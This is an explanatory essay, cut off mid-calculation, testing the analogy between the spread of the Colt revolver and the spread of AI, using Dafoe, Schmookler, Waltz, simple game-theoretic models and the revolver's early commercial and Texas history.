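# Comparing AI with the spread of weapons: the Colt revolver, firearms and the claim that one adopter forces the rest

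## What the comparison with weapons claims

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from the history of weapons. They usually cite guns, particularly the revolver that the American manufacturer Samuel Colt sold in the middle of the nineteenth century. The argument is roughly that once some people had guns, everybody else had to get them, and that AI will spread the same way, so holding back is useless.

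The comparison takes its motto from a popular American saying, "God created men, and Sam Colt made them equal." Nobody seems to know how old it is. In *Sam Houston made us free; Sam Colt made us equal*, the phrase researcher Barry Popik records a Texan version from 1952, when the newspaper columnist Gene Howe was already calling it one of the state's earliest sayings. A Colt of the old West also supposedly had a verse on its handle ending "I will equalize". In *Be not afraid of any man, no matter what his size*, Popik found no evidence of any such gun and traces the lines to a short story that newspapers ran in 1931. These sayings are decent evidence of what later Americans believed about the revolver, but poor evidence of what it did.

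In *The great equalizer*, a newsletter column for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, the economist Eric Crampton (2026) credits the slogan to Colt himself (without a source) and applies it to government. A minister has a handful of staff, while the ministry has hundreds or thousands. Officials can deliver hundreds of pages of draft law at the deadline, too late for the minister to do much about them. Crampton writes that for less than five hundred dollars a month, the minister can now subscribe to one of the best AI models, which will go through the draft in minutes and show where it departs from the instructions.

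Up to this point, Crampton describes the weak catching up with the strong. He then makes a different argument, that officials will use AI too, that it is "a bit of an arms race", and that ministers "should not go unarmed". If both sides have the assistant, the minister gains on the ministry only if it helps an office of five more than a staff of five hundred. It might, but Crampton does not argue that it does. His closing line warns ministers about the disadvantage of going without AI.

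### Three lessons from the gun

People draw three lessons from guns, and Crampton's column contains two of them. His closing warning is a claim of *compelled adoption*, that someone takes up a technology because a rival's use of it would leave them at too great a disadvantage without it. His case for the subscription is an *equaliser argument*, that a cheap, powerful tool removes the advantage of the strong over the weak. The third lesson is the *futility of restraint*, that a decision not to build, buy or use an available technology never lasts.

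Writers easily move from one lesson of the weapons comparison to another. *God created men; Sam Altman made them equal*, an essay on the personal website taylor.town, puts OpenAI's chief executive in Colt's place and lists studies in which weaker performers gain more from AI than strong ones. Among management consultants, low performers' scores rose by 43% and high performers' by 17%. These figures are relevant to the equaliser argument, at least within a single job. The writer also argues that affordable firearms made the conquest of the American West and the Civil War "inevitable", and that cheap AI may do something similar, but a study of consultants could not support that claim.

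In politics, the lesson about restraint has the most influence. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports several examples. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that in military AI "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do what people intend. Senator Ted Cruz has cited the race with China as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly.

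Read strictly, Vance's and Hegseth's remarks are about the danger of one country holding back while its rival carries on. They leave open whether both countries could hold back together. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, recalls a 2015 open letter in which a group of AI and robotics researchers wrote that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". The researchers believed as firmly as Hegseth does that one adopter forces the rest, but they saw this as a reason to stop the race before it began.

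An invented example helps separate the lessons. Two villages, Overton and Marsh, are quarreling over a pasture when a gun seller arrives. Overton has twice the people and most of the money.

Suppose his guns are expensive and deadly. Overton buys fifty. Marsh, which would otherwise lose the pasture, sells its oxen and buys ten. Marsh was forced to adopt, and the villages are less equal than before, since Overton's advantage has grown from two to one in people to five to one in guns. But restraint was possible, because the seller has to cross a single bridge that both villages can see, and they could have agreed to turn him back.

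Now suppose the seller offers cheap wall guns that can protect a house but are too heavy to carry to a fight. Marsh buys some, and Overton can no longer push it around. In this case the equaliser argument holds. Overton feels no pressure to buy guns, because Marsh can't use its own to attack. Marsh's elders could still have kept the seller out if they objected to guns more than to Overton's bullying.

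Or suppose he brings light fowling pieces that are good for shooting ducks but useless against people, and so simple that any smith who has handled one can make another. The elders of both villages forbid them, but within a year every barn has one. Restraint has failed completely, but no one took up a gun out of fear of the other village, and Overton is still the stronger village by the same margin.

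The comparison makes three claims, and each depends on different things. Whether one adopter forces the rest to follow depends on what the weapon does to a neighbour who lacks it. Whether the weapon makes people more equal in power depends on its price, and on whether having more people or money still gives an advantage once everyone is armed. Whether a ban fails depends on how easily people can make or smuggle the weapon. Evidence that a nation bought muskets out of fear therefore does not show whether a treaty could have stopped the trade.

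George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, separates the question of whether a weapon spreads from the question of whom it strengthens. Orwell argued that a cheap and simple weapon gives the common people a chance, "so long as there is no answer to it", while a complex one strengthens those who are already strong. He counted muskets and rifles among the simple weapons, and tanks, battleships and bombers among the complex ones. He thought only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to make the atomic bomb. He still expected Russia to have it within a few years, and he expected its spread to produce a few equally matched great powers and leave everybody else in a hopeless position.

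### Diffusion, arms races and technology races

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first users to others, by sale, copying, theft or independent invention. A technology can spread because people are compelled to adopt it, but also because it is profitable, convenient or useful for hunting. The fact that a technology reached everyone is therefore weak evidence that anyone had to have it.

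*Arms race* is a narrower term for two or more rivals building up weapons quickly, each in response to the other. A single purchase under threat, like Marsh's ten guns, does not qualify. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace set a numerical threshold. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25. The rivals must also be roughly equal in strength, and their rivalry must drive the spending. Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, applies Wallace's threshold to AI. His examples of arms races are the British and German navies before 1914 and the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. He contrasts these with an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. In an interview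 with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", won by whichever military organisation manages to absorb the technology.

Scharre's figures are less conclusive than they seem. Other scholars define an arms race differently, some without any number. Scharre concedes that most investment in AI is private but replies that most of this money does not go into weapons. That is a fair objection to the word "arms", but it does not show that the competition is mild. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), adds that rivals can count battleships but have no agreed way to tell who is ahead in AI. Research spending, business adoption, manufacturing capacity and military systems in service each give a different answer.

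A *technology race* is a contest to be first to develop a technology, as distinct from a contest to adopt one that already exists. (Scharre writes of a "technology race to adopt AI", so usage varies.) RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the American research institute and the University of Pennsylvania, covers the race to develop artificial general intelligence, chiefly between the United States and China. The term usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Unlike people who buy guns from a seller, the competitors in this race are trying to develop the technology themselves.

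Winning such a race may matter less than the racers suppose. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison perhaps won that race, and he got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and today every developed country has electricity. Alexander applies this to AI only if it is a "normal" transformative technology, on the order of electricity or the car. The RAND collection treats that condition as less certain. It includes a debate over whether general AI would upset the nuclear balance or would mainly put destructive power into many more hands. Only the second danger has much to do with the Colt revolver comparison.

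### The revolver as a finished product

When the United States went to war with Mexico, the government ordered a thousand revolvers from Colt for $25,000, according to *Samuel Colt*, a short biography from Connecticut History. Each $25 bought the army a complete weapon. Anyone who could pay could have the same weapon, and buyers knew in advance what it did.

Only some AI is like this. An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, which computers adjust during training until the model does its tasks well. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, and its developer usually keeps the weights private and sells access. A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes them, so anyone can download, run and alter the model.

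Crampton's minister is renting a frontier model. It is a finished product, like the revolver, but the seller can cut off the minister's access, whereas Colt could not take back a pistol he had sold. Open-weight models are more like the revolver. Nobody can recall them once people have copies, and users can remove the developer's safeguards. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the best open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking and other cyber skills.

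The contest among the leading developers, and between the two governments behind many of them, is different because it is partly about inventing the technology. Marsh knew that Overton had fifty guns, whereas a government that speeds up because its rival will soon have some unprecedented AI system is relying on predictions about both the rival and the system. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) grants that people in AI say they are racing and are plainly going fast, but argues that it does not follow that going fast is good for them, even selfishly. A villager with a new revolver at least knows which way it will fire. The developer of a system more capable than any before it has no such assurance about how it will behave, as Hegseth partly admits in his phrase about imperfect alignment.

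### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy compares a source case, which we know, with a target case, which we are asking about. The two are alike in certain respects and the source has some further feature, so we conclude that the target has that feature too, or something like it. The conclusion is never certain, and it can be very weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* includes an example from Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that the other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The similarities Reid listed are reasonable, but he had no account of how orbits, moons or rotation produce life.

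In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse diagrammed analogies with the source case in one column and the target case in another. Likenesses run horizontally between the columns, and causes run vertically within each. On her account an analogy is acceptable only if the vertical relation is causal and the features that produce the effect in the source case are not known to differ in the target. Adding irrelevant likenesses does not strengthen the analogy. For example, the revolver and the AI model were both new, both American and both the work of gifted salesmen, but those likenesses give no reason to expect them to have similar effects.

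The cases need not look alike. Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things are similar. Current in a wire obeys $\Delta v = iR$ (voltage difference equals current times resistance), and an ideal fluid in a pipe obeys $\Delta p = \dot{V}k$ (pressure difference equals flow rate times a constant). The analogy is excellent even though water is nothing like electricity. Scharre remarks that AI is not a weapon and is more like electricity or the combustion engine. That counts against the label "arms race" but doesn't refute the comparison with guns. Refuting it requires finding a difference in the relation that the argument carries over from guns to AI, and that relation is different for each lesson.

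| Lesson | Relation in the gun case | What must hold for AI | A difference that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled adoption | A group without guns loses land or lives to a neighbour that has them | Going without AI costs a state, firm or person something comparable | The rival's AI does those without it little harm, or AI harms its own user more than it helps |
| Equaliser argument | A cheap gun does more for a weak person than for a strong one | The same AI does more for the small office than for the large ministry | The strong have better models, or more people and computers to put them to use |
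| Futility of restraint | Many people can make or smuggle guns, so bans leak | Many people can make or copy the AI, so limits leak | Only a few companies can build it, and outsiders can watch them |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists textbook guidelines for arguments by analogy, including that a more modest conclusion is easier to support and that ignorance of either case weakens the argument. The history of guns could quite easily support the claim that some rivals will feel pressure to adopt AI, but the motto and the politics built on it need the much stronger claim that every rival must adopt it.

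## The argument that one adopter forces the rest

The claim that every rival must adopt needs four premises.

1. Groups that adopt the technology gain a large advantage over groups that do not.
2. The other groups can obtain it, by buying, copying, stealing or inventing it.
3. For those groups, going without is worse than adopting, and no defence, alliance or other reply will do instead.
4. Nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back.

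Conclusion: the technology spreads to all of them.

A large advantage for one side does not settle what the other side should do about it, though in conversation people usually go straight from the first premise to the conclusion. When Overton bought its fifty guns, Marsh could have walled the pasture, allied with a third village, or paid Overton rent for the grazing and kept its oxen. Marsh had to buy guns only if each of these options was worse.

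Access matters because a group can suffer badly from a weapon it cannot get. If the gun seller refuses to deal with Marsh, Overton takes the pasture and the guns spread no further. The premise about agreements matters because rivals who foresee the outcome may prefer to agree to stop. For that, they need to be able to detect and punish cheating. Overton and Marsh had a bridge that both could watch, but most rivals have no such easy way to check on each other.

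### Competition as the force behind technology

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has given one of the fullest versions of the argument. In a February 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he cited a saying from the history of technology that technology forces nobody to do anything and only opens a door. He agreed, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

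When a new technology appears, many groups ignore it or play with it. Then one group uses it in a way that brings an advantage in wealth or war. Sooner or later that group puts pressure on the others, who either adopt the technology too or lose their resources to that group. Dafoe describes this as selection at several levels. People can decide locally what to build, for any reason, but a way of life needs resources to last and spread, so it faces economic competition. Even a people with centuries of peace behind it eventually meets a hostile neighbour. In his thesis he put the natural environment above both economic and military competition, since a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its land. In 2015 he named the theory *military-economic adaptationism*. It holds that competition leaves open only some of the paths that a society and its technology could take together.

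Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the samurai were back at the top of society. Dafoe says the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology, though many historians would not go so far. The arrangement lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in steamships that could move upwind without sails, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and said he would return in a year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, whose new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

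Dafoe picked it because it is a good example of compulsion. He says that most cases are much less clear, since people also imitate societies they look up to, which tend to be rich and powerful. This is a large concession, because if people usually admire the same societies they fear, the historical record will seldom show whether admiration or fear led a particular people to buy a particular gun.

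Japan also shows that the argument doesn't predict when a country will be forced to adopt a weapon. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, remarked that the sea had protected Japan and that a people on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. Since a country can hold out for two centuries, the argument is of limited use to somebody deciding this year whether to build a weapon, unless they also know how soon a rival could threaten them.

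Dafoe's other example, from the historian Thomas Hughes, is Britain's electricity supply. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited British ideas about democracy, until the cost became excessive and the country adopted a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament legislated for the grid in 1926 and it was running well before the war. The example therefore illustrates economic pressure better than military pressure.

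Wiblin objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and nobody there designs a city or a housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but answered that governments still respond to talk of falling behind an adversary, and that groups adapt without waiting to be invaded. He compared this to aircraft design. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building one plane after another and watching them crash, and governments similarly imagine the war they might lose and reform in advance. Dafoe calls this *vicarious selection*.

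The idea that the mere thought of competition can drive adoption is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. It lets a theorist attribute adoption after an attack to competition, and adoption after eighty quiet years to the thought of competition. Dafoe grants that someone could equally say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness was driving the behaviour. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing peoples under heavy threat with similar peoples under little threat, to see which adopted sooner.

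### The parable of the tribes

In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), the American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler made the same kind of argument about the whole of civilisation. He says the idea came to him in 1970, during the nuclear arms race. He asks the reader to imagine several tribes living within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, all may have it. But if one prefers conquest, it may wipe out one neighbour and take its land, conquer a second and remake it to serve the conqueror, and drive a third to some poor and inaccessible place, while a fourth defends itself by becoming more like the tribe it fears. In every case, Schmookler writes, the "ways of power" spread, so that "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power".

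Of these four outcomes, only imitation is compelled adoption in the sense that matters for the revolver. In the others, the weapon ends up everywhere because the people without it have died, lost their independence or moved away. Someone who finds a gun in every house two hundred years later cannot tell from the guns which of these happened. People who say "everyone had to get guns" are usually thinking of the survivors. In Dafoe's theory, too, a group either adopts or gives way to a group that has.

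Schmookler's account does not require anybody to want power very much. He compares societies to a species of white moth in Britain that darkened over generations as coal dust settled on everything, because predators could easily spot the pale ones. Likewise, most people in history spent their lives farming and praying, but the societies that survived were the ones better at war. He adds that people, unlike moths, can see the danger and deliberately adapt to it.

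He also distinguishes having a choice from having a free choice. A man with a gun at his back who hears "your money or your life" does choose, but he would rather keep his money and walk on. A crowd in a burning theatre may be in the same position without a robber. If nobody organises an orderly exit, each person must either burn or trample somebody, and the result is a panic that nobody wanted.

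Schmookler qualifies the theory heavily. He allows that weak ways of life can survive for centuries beside strong ones, and that antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty spread because people want them. He notes that conquerors often leave the conquered much as they were, especially when the two societies are similarly developed, and that the Mongols who conquered China were absorbed by it. He says the relative weight of power and choice in modernisation must remain an open question. He also admits the main weakness in his evidence. Societies have grown more powerful, but this does not prove that selection for power was the cause, since many of the same changes also helped people get other things they wanted.

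Some of that evidence is thin. To show that states imitate each other out of fear, he quotes C. N. Parkinson's chain in which France arose from fear of England, Great Britain from fear of Spain, Germany from fear of France, and so on through Austria to Italy, but this gives only one cause for each country. The economist W. W. Rostow provides better evidence. He reviewed the cases of industrialisation one by one and found that a reaction to foreign intrusion, actual or threatened, was relevant in all of them, which is a much weaker claim than that it was decisive.

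Schmookler's remedy follows from the fourth premise. The tribes are trapped because no higher authority exists to stop an aggressor, so he hopes for a world order strong enough to do that, though he admits it is far from clear how to create one. He does not advise the peaceful tribes to attack first.

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, made a narrower claim in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states have no government above them, so each must look after itself, and those that do so badly suffer for it. Competing states therefore tend to copy the military innovations of the most capable and inventive country, until the main contenders' weapons look much the same all over the world. Waltz described this as a tendency, and an individual state could still act foolishly and suffer the consequences.

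Two other points in Waltz's book weaken the argument. He treated alliances as a normal response to a stronger rival, alongside building up one's own forces, but the third premise has to rule out alliances. He also observed that few states die, whereas many firms do. If that is right, conquest eliminates lagging states too slowly to explain why modern states have such similar weapons, and copying must account for most of the similarity. States may copy out of fear, but they also copy out of admiration or because an arms seller approached them.

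### The historians who stress choice

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this way of talking. Dafoe, who was on the losing side of the dispute, described it to 80,000 Hours. He had been a doctoral student at Cornell, in a department prominent in the opposing school. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, writers such as Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner wrote about technology almost as if it were a being that had its own direction and that humans served. A later generation, the *social constructivists*, replied that a close look at the history shows people with interests and ideologies making decisions, along with many dead ends and rival visions. In their view, nothing had settled in advance that the bicycle or the aeroplane would look as it does. They dismissed the older view as *technological determinism*, roughly the idea that technology develops by its own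 logic and society adapts to it. Dafoe's teachers told him that nobody serious held it.

Wiblin suggested that the constructivists were partly motivated by moral annoyance. People who adopt something harmful can always say that competition left them no choice, and the constructivists wanted to reply that those people did it and are responsible. Dafoe agreed, and said that people now make the same complaint about AI, that talking about artificial general intelligence as something that is simply coming deprives citizens of the chance to imagine it otherwise. Dotson (2015) belongs to a line of research on how people come to believe that a technology is obligatory or unavoidable. That belief has its own causes, and people can hold it about technologies they could refuse.

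Military historians have a similar dispute about gunpowder weapons. *Guns and Government* (2017), a comparative study of Europe and Japan, contrasts the determinist view that these weapons were the main cause of change with critics' view that several causes acted together. The determinist view has tended to be more popular with the public, partly because it is simpler and clearer than the alternatives. The critics have also not agreed on an alternative explanation. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, argues that military historians can fall into determinism without noticing, and that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative.

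Dafoe replies that the two camps are looking at different scales. Scholars who study a workshop or a committee nearly always conclude that individuals and ideas mattered, while those who study a thousand years nearly always find patterns that no individual chose. He illustrates this with an imaginary science of water. One school has shown that wind makes ripples, and another that thrown rocks make waves. Then an eccentric reports that the water is always highest when the Moon is overhead. He can't explain how the Moon would do this, and the others laugh at him, but he is right about the tides. Dafoe argues that wars are similarly rare in any one person's daily life but ubiquitous over the centuries, so historians who study events up close will tend to miss them. He proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism behind the long-run patterns.

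The reply explains why many detailed case studies in which somebody could have chosen otherwise do not refute a long-run trend. It does not show that the trend exists or that competition causes it. People can calculate the Moon's pull in advance, but they cannot do the same for the pressure of competition.

It also limits how the theory can be used. The theory describes long-run trends, so it can't predict particular decisions about weapons or AI systems, which specific people make over months and years. Dafoe seems to accept this. In the same interview, he explained that he joined DeepMind partly because, at pivotal moments in history, a lot depends on the ideas and character of the few people in the room.

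### Two rivals

A small game shows how two rivals can both adopt a weapon even though each would prefer that neither had it. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result. Higher payoffs are better, and each cell lists A's first.

| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by adopting alone, so A adopts. If A expects B to adopt, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by adopting, so A still adopts. A does not need to know B's intentions, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both adopt and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The result is the same even if both sides are peaceful and each knows that the other is.

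The four premises are built into the game. Adopting alone brings an advantage (4 against 1), both sides can adopt, and holding back against an adopter gives the worst result in the table. The table has no third row for a wall or an alliance. If A had a defence worth 2.5 when B adopted, A would build it instead of adopting.

The premise about agreements is the easiest to examine, because we can calculate how much enforcement the rivals need. Adopting is better than holding back by exactly 1, whatever the other side does. If an inspector always caught adopters and fined them a little more than 1, both sides would do better to hold back. If the inspector caught only half of them, the fine would have to be a little more than 2.

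Rivals can sometimes hold back without the inspector. Suppose they play the same game every year, each can see what the other did, and each has vowed to adopt for good if the other ever does. Let $\delta$ be the weight a player gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. Holding back for ever is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. Adopting now brings 4 this year and 2 in every later year, which is worth $4 + 2\delta/(1-\delta)$. Holding back is at least as good whenever $\delta \geq 1/2$, so the threat of retaliation alone can keep two fairly patient rivals from adopting.

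Mutual restraint can last only if countries can see whether others have adopted a weapon and have time to respond. If a country can build the weapon in secret, or win the whole contest with it at once, the pressure to adopt returns. The argument that one adopter forces the rest is therefore most convincing for technologies that are easy to hide and quickly decisive. It fits less well for cheap, conspicuous ones that give a small advantage, like most guns.

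### Ten groups, and the number needed to start a cascade

Because the revolver argument involves many groups, the question is how many must adopt before the rest follow. The economist Thomas Schelling developed a way to analyse such cases in a 1973 article, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. In one of his examples, professional ice hockey players went without helmets because the other players did, even when they thought it silly. Schelling plotted the payoff from each of two choices against the number of other people who had made one of them, and looked at where the lines crossed.

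Suppose there are ten identical groups, again with invented numbers. Let $k$ be the number of *other* groups that have adopted the weapon. A group that holds back gets $10 - k$, because it loses 1 for each armed neighbour. A group that adopts gets $8 - 0.5k$, because it loses 2 at the outset for the weapon and everything that goes with it, but then loses only 0.5 for each armed neighbour.

| Others who have adopted ($k$) | Holding back pays | Adopting pays | Better choice |
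|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Hold back |
| 1 | 9 | 7.5 | Hold back |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | No difference |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | Adopt |
| 9 | 1 | 3.5 | Adopt |

Adopting is better when $8 - 0.5k > 10 - k$, which simplifies to $k > 4$. If one group arms itself, out of ambition or by mistake, the other nine each get 9 without the weapon and would get 7.5 with it. They are worse off than before, but they have no reason to adopt. The lone adopter would also do better by giving the weapon up. The same is true with two or three adopters. Once five groups have adopted, each of the remaining five faces $k = 5$ and adopts, and soon all ten have the weapon and get 3.5 each, down from 10.

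The same ten groups, with the same payoffs, can therefore settle with either none of them armed or all of them armed, because no group would gain by switching alone. Disarming is harder than staying unarmed, since six groups would have to give up the weapon together before the other four gained by following.

The premise that nobody can enforce an agreement matters much less here. In the two-player game, a promise to hold back is worthless without a penalty, because each side gains by breaking it. Among the ten groups, a group that expects fewer than four others to adopt has no wish to cheat. The groups need confidence in one another, but talk alone can undermine it. If enough people announce that the weapon's spread is inevitable, each group may come to expect at least five others to adopt. Adopting then becomes sensible, and the prediction comes true because people believed it. In the two-player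 game the same announcement changes nothing, because both sides were going to adopt anyway. The constructivists' worry about talk of inevitability is therefore serious in situations like that of the ten groups, but irrelevant in those like the two-player game.

The general condition is simple. Write $H(k)$ for the payoff from holding back when $k$ others have adopted, and $A(k)$ for the payoff from adopting. One adopter is enough to set off the rest only if

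$$A(1) > H(1).$$

The cascade reaches every group in a set of identical groups only if adopting also beats holding back at every higher $k$. The two-player game meets the condition, since 2 is more than 1, but the ten groups do not, since 7.5 is less than 9.

Changing one number reverses the result. Suppose that each armed neighbour lowers an unarmed group's payoff by 3 instead of 1, so that holding back yields $10 - 3k$. At $k = 0$ nobody wants the weapon, as before. At $k = 1$ holding back yields 7 and adopting yields 7.5, so a single adopter leads all the rest to adopt. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens when the loss per armed neighbour is more than 2.5. In this model, evidence that peoples under threat took up guns faster than others is evidence that their loss per armed neighbour was high.

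Real groups are not identical. Suppose that only one of the ten, perhaps a people on open grassland, suffers the heavier loss of 3, and the others suffer 1. When the first adopter appears, the exposed group arms itself. The remaining eight now face $k = 2$, compare 8 with 7, and stay unarmed, so the spread stops at two. People on an island or behind mountains might not count the first adopter as a neighbour at all, which is roughly what happened to Japan until the steamship. Schmookler's tribes live "within reach of one another", and a good part of his argument depends on that condition.

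### From "it will spread" to "we should be first"

Even if a technology is going to reach every group, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry to adopt it. A government could conclude that it should be ready to adopt in good time, or that it should wait and buy a cheaper and better version from whoever went first. In AI, however, many people go straight from expecting the technology to spread to thinking they must hurry. *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, the summary of the interview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes companies, countries and researchers who are deeply worried about AI but still feel compelled to push ahead, because they think less careful actors would otherwise develop it at around the same time.

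That reasoning depends on premises of its own. It holds only if the rival will get there soon whatever we do, our hurrying makes the rival hurry only a little or not at all, and arriving first brings a lasting benefit. The version about careful and careless developers also requires that the careful ones stay careful while they race.

Dafoe gives some support to the claim that if one developer held back, another would build the technology. He notes that the basic ideas behind modern AI existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and a breakthrough that one person missed would soon have come from another. This is good reason to think that a single developer cannot keep such a technology from the world by abstaining. It also suggests that a developer who rushes will not bring the technology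 much sooner, and that others will soon have it too.

The claim about lasting benefit is hard to reconcile with the second of the original four premises, that others can obtain the technology. If they can obtain it quickly, the first adopter's advantage is brief. In the yearly game between two rivals, the first adopter gets 4 for one year and 2 every year after that, and a patient player would have preferred to stay at 3. A lead is worth far more if the leader can use it to stop others from obtaining the technology, but then the argument that it will spread to all of them fails. Someone who holds both views has to explain how being first can bring a lasting lead if the technology is so easy to get that holding back is pointless.

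A lead of a few months might be enough to win a war or to shape the rules under which everyone else adopts. Anyone who believes this about AI should say so and give reasons, because the history of guns offers little support for it. Japan industrialised long after the Western powers, yet according to Dafoe it could contest control of Asia with the United States and Britain in the Second World War, nearly ninety years after Perry's visit. Being late did it great harm, but it did catch up. The payoffs also leave out the chance that the technology brings disaster on its adopter, which would change the game again.

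Dafoe works for DeepMind, one of the companies in the race. Part of his case for joining was that its leaders were likely to be influential anyway and that he judged them to be safety-minded, which is a mild form of the argument about careful developers. But according to the summary of the interview, he thinks company policies won't be enough for much more powerful models, and he calls for coordinated international governance rather than concluding that careful developers only need to move faster. His proposal assumes that an international agreement could be enforced.

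## How the Colt revolver spread

The argument's motto comes from the Colt revolver, so the revolver should be a favourable case for the claim that one adopter forces the rest. Samuel Colt patented it in the United States in 1836, but there was little demand for it for about ten years.

Most pistols of the time fired one shot before the owner had to reload. Colt's had a cylinder with several loaded chambers, and cocking the hammer turned the cylinder until the next chamber lined up with the barrel. American Heritage's *Gunmaker To The World* (2025), a profile of Colt in a popular history magazine, mentions an earlier revolving flintlock that Elisha Collier of Boston patented in England in 1818, but its owner had to turn the cylinder by hand.

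### A weapon without customers

In March 1836 a group of New York investors set up the Patent Arms Manufacturing Company in Paterson, New Jersey, to make Colt's guns. Castro (1979), in *From the Beginning*, a paper for the American Society of Arms Collectors, puts the subscribed capital at $230,000 and Colt's royalty at one or two dollars a gun. The factory started with rifles in 1837 and added pistols late that year. Colt gave pistols to officials, showed them at fairs, and spent so much on entertaining in Washington that the treasurer, his cousin Dudley Selden, complained about the liquor bill and, as American Heritage quotes him, did not believe in trying to "raise the character of your gun by old Madeira".

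The army was not persuaded either. Colt's guns used a *percussion cap*, a small cap of explosive that went off when the hammer struck it, and according to *Patents for the Revolving Pistol* the army thought this too new to rely on. A competition at West Point rejected the design as too complicated. Colt then took samples to Florida, where the army was fighting the Seminole, and sold fifty rifles there. Castro describes them as delicate and easily put out of order, but Colonel William Harney liked them and credited them with driving the Seminole out of the Everglades. In 1840 the army ordered a hundred carbines at $40 each. Even in the Civil War, according to Nelson in the magazine *Connecticut Explored*, the government paid no more than $20 for a rifle musket of the best grade.

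Early in 1842 a naval officer wrote that some of the guns had proved "an entire failure" in testing. Colt replied that John Ehlers, who had taken control of the company, was having them made badly on purpose. The factory closed that September, and Ehlers got the guns and machinery for $6,000. Castro cites an estimate of 3,200 pistols for the whole venture, while American Heritage gives 2,700.

Price and fragility probably explain much of the failure. The Paterson Museum's *Colt Patersons* also attributes it to the timing of national events, and a financial panic did hit the country in 1837, just as the factory began production. No customer feared anyone else's revolvers either, because nobody else had many. The argument that one adopter forces the rest starts from a first adopter with a large advantage. It doesn't explain how a weapon gets that first adopter, which the revolver nearly failed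 to do.

### Surplus pistols in Texas

The Republic of Texas, which was independent until the end of 1845, bought Colts for its navy in 1839. Castro counts 180 pistols, 180 carbines and 100 rifles. The East Texas Historical Association's *The Weapon That Changed A Frontier* (2026) gives 160 guns, and other writers give 130 pistols. Early in 1844, as the government was retiring the navy, Captain John Coffee Hays collected some of its revolvers for his company of Texas Rangers, mounted volunteers who fought the Comanche and Mexican forces. The Rangers were the most famous users of the early Colt, and according to Texas Escapes, a local history site, Hays gave each man two.

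On 8 June 1844, in the fight now called Walker's Creek, Hays and about fifteen Rangers met a Comanche war party, usually put at eighty men, in the hills north of San Antonio. According to *History Friday*, an account on the Chicago Boyz blog, Comanche warriors usually drew the fire of men with single-shot guns, then attacked with arrows while the men reloaded, which took at least a minute with a long gun. This time the Rangers put aside their empty rifles and drew revolvers.

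The Rangers won, but sources disagree about the Comanche losses. Samuel Walker, who fought there, later put the Comanche dead at 42. True West magazine says thirty, and American Heritage says the Rangers killed or wounded half the party. According to the San Antonio Report, the Rangers never agreed on how many Comanche they had faced. In the account of the *Battle of Walker's Creek* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a long-range rifle shot ended the fight, so revolvers alone did not win it.

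### Shots per minute

Nobody seems to have timed these weapons against each other, but a rough calculation shows where the revolver's advantage lay. Suppose a weapon holds $n$ shots, fires one every $t$ seconds, and takes $R$ seconds to reload. Its average rate in a long fight is

$$\frac{60n}{nt + R}$$

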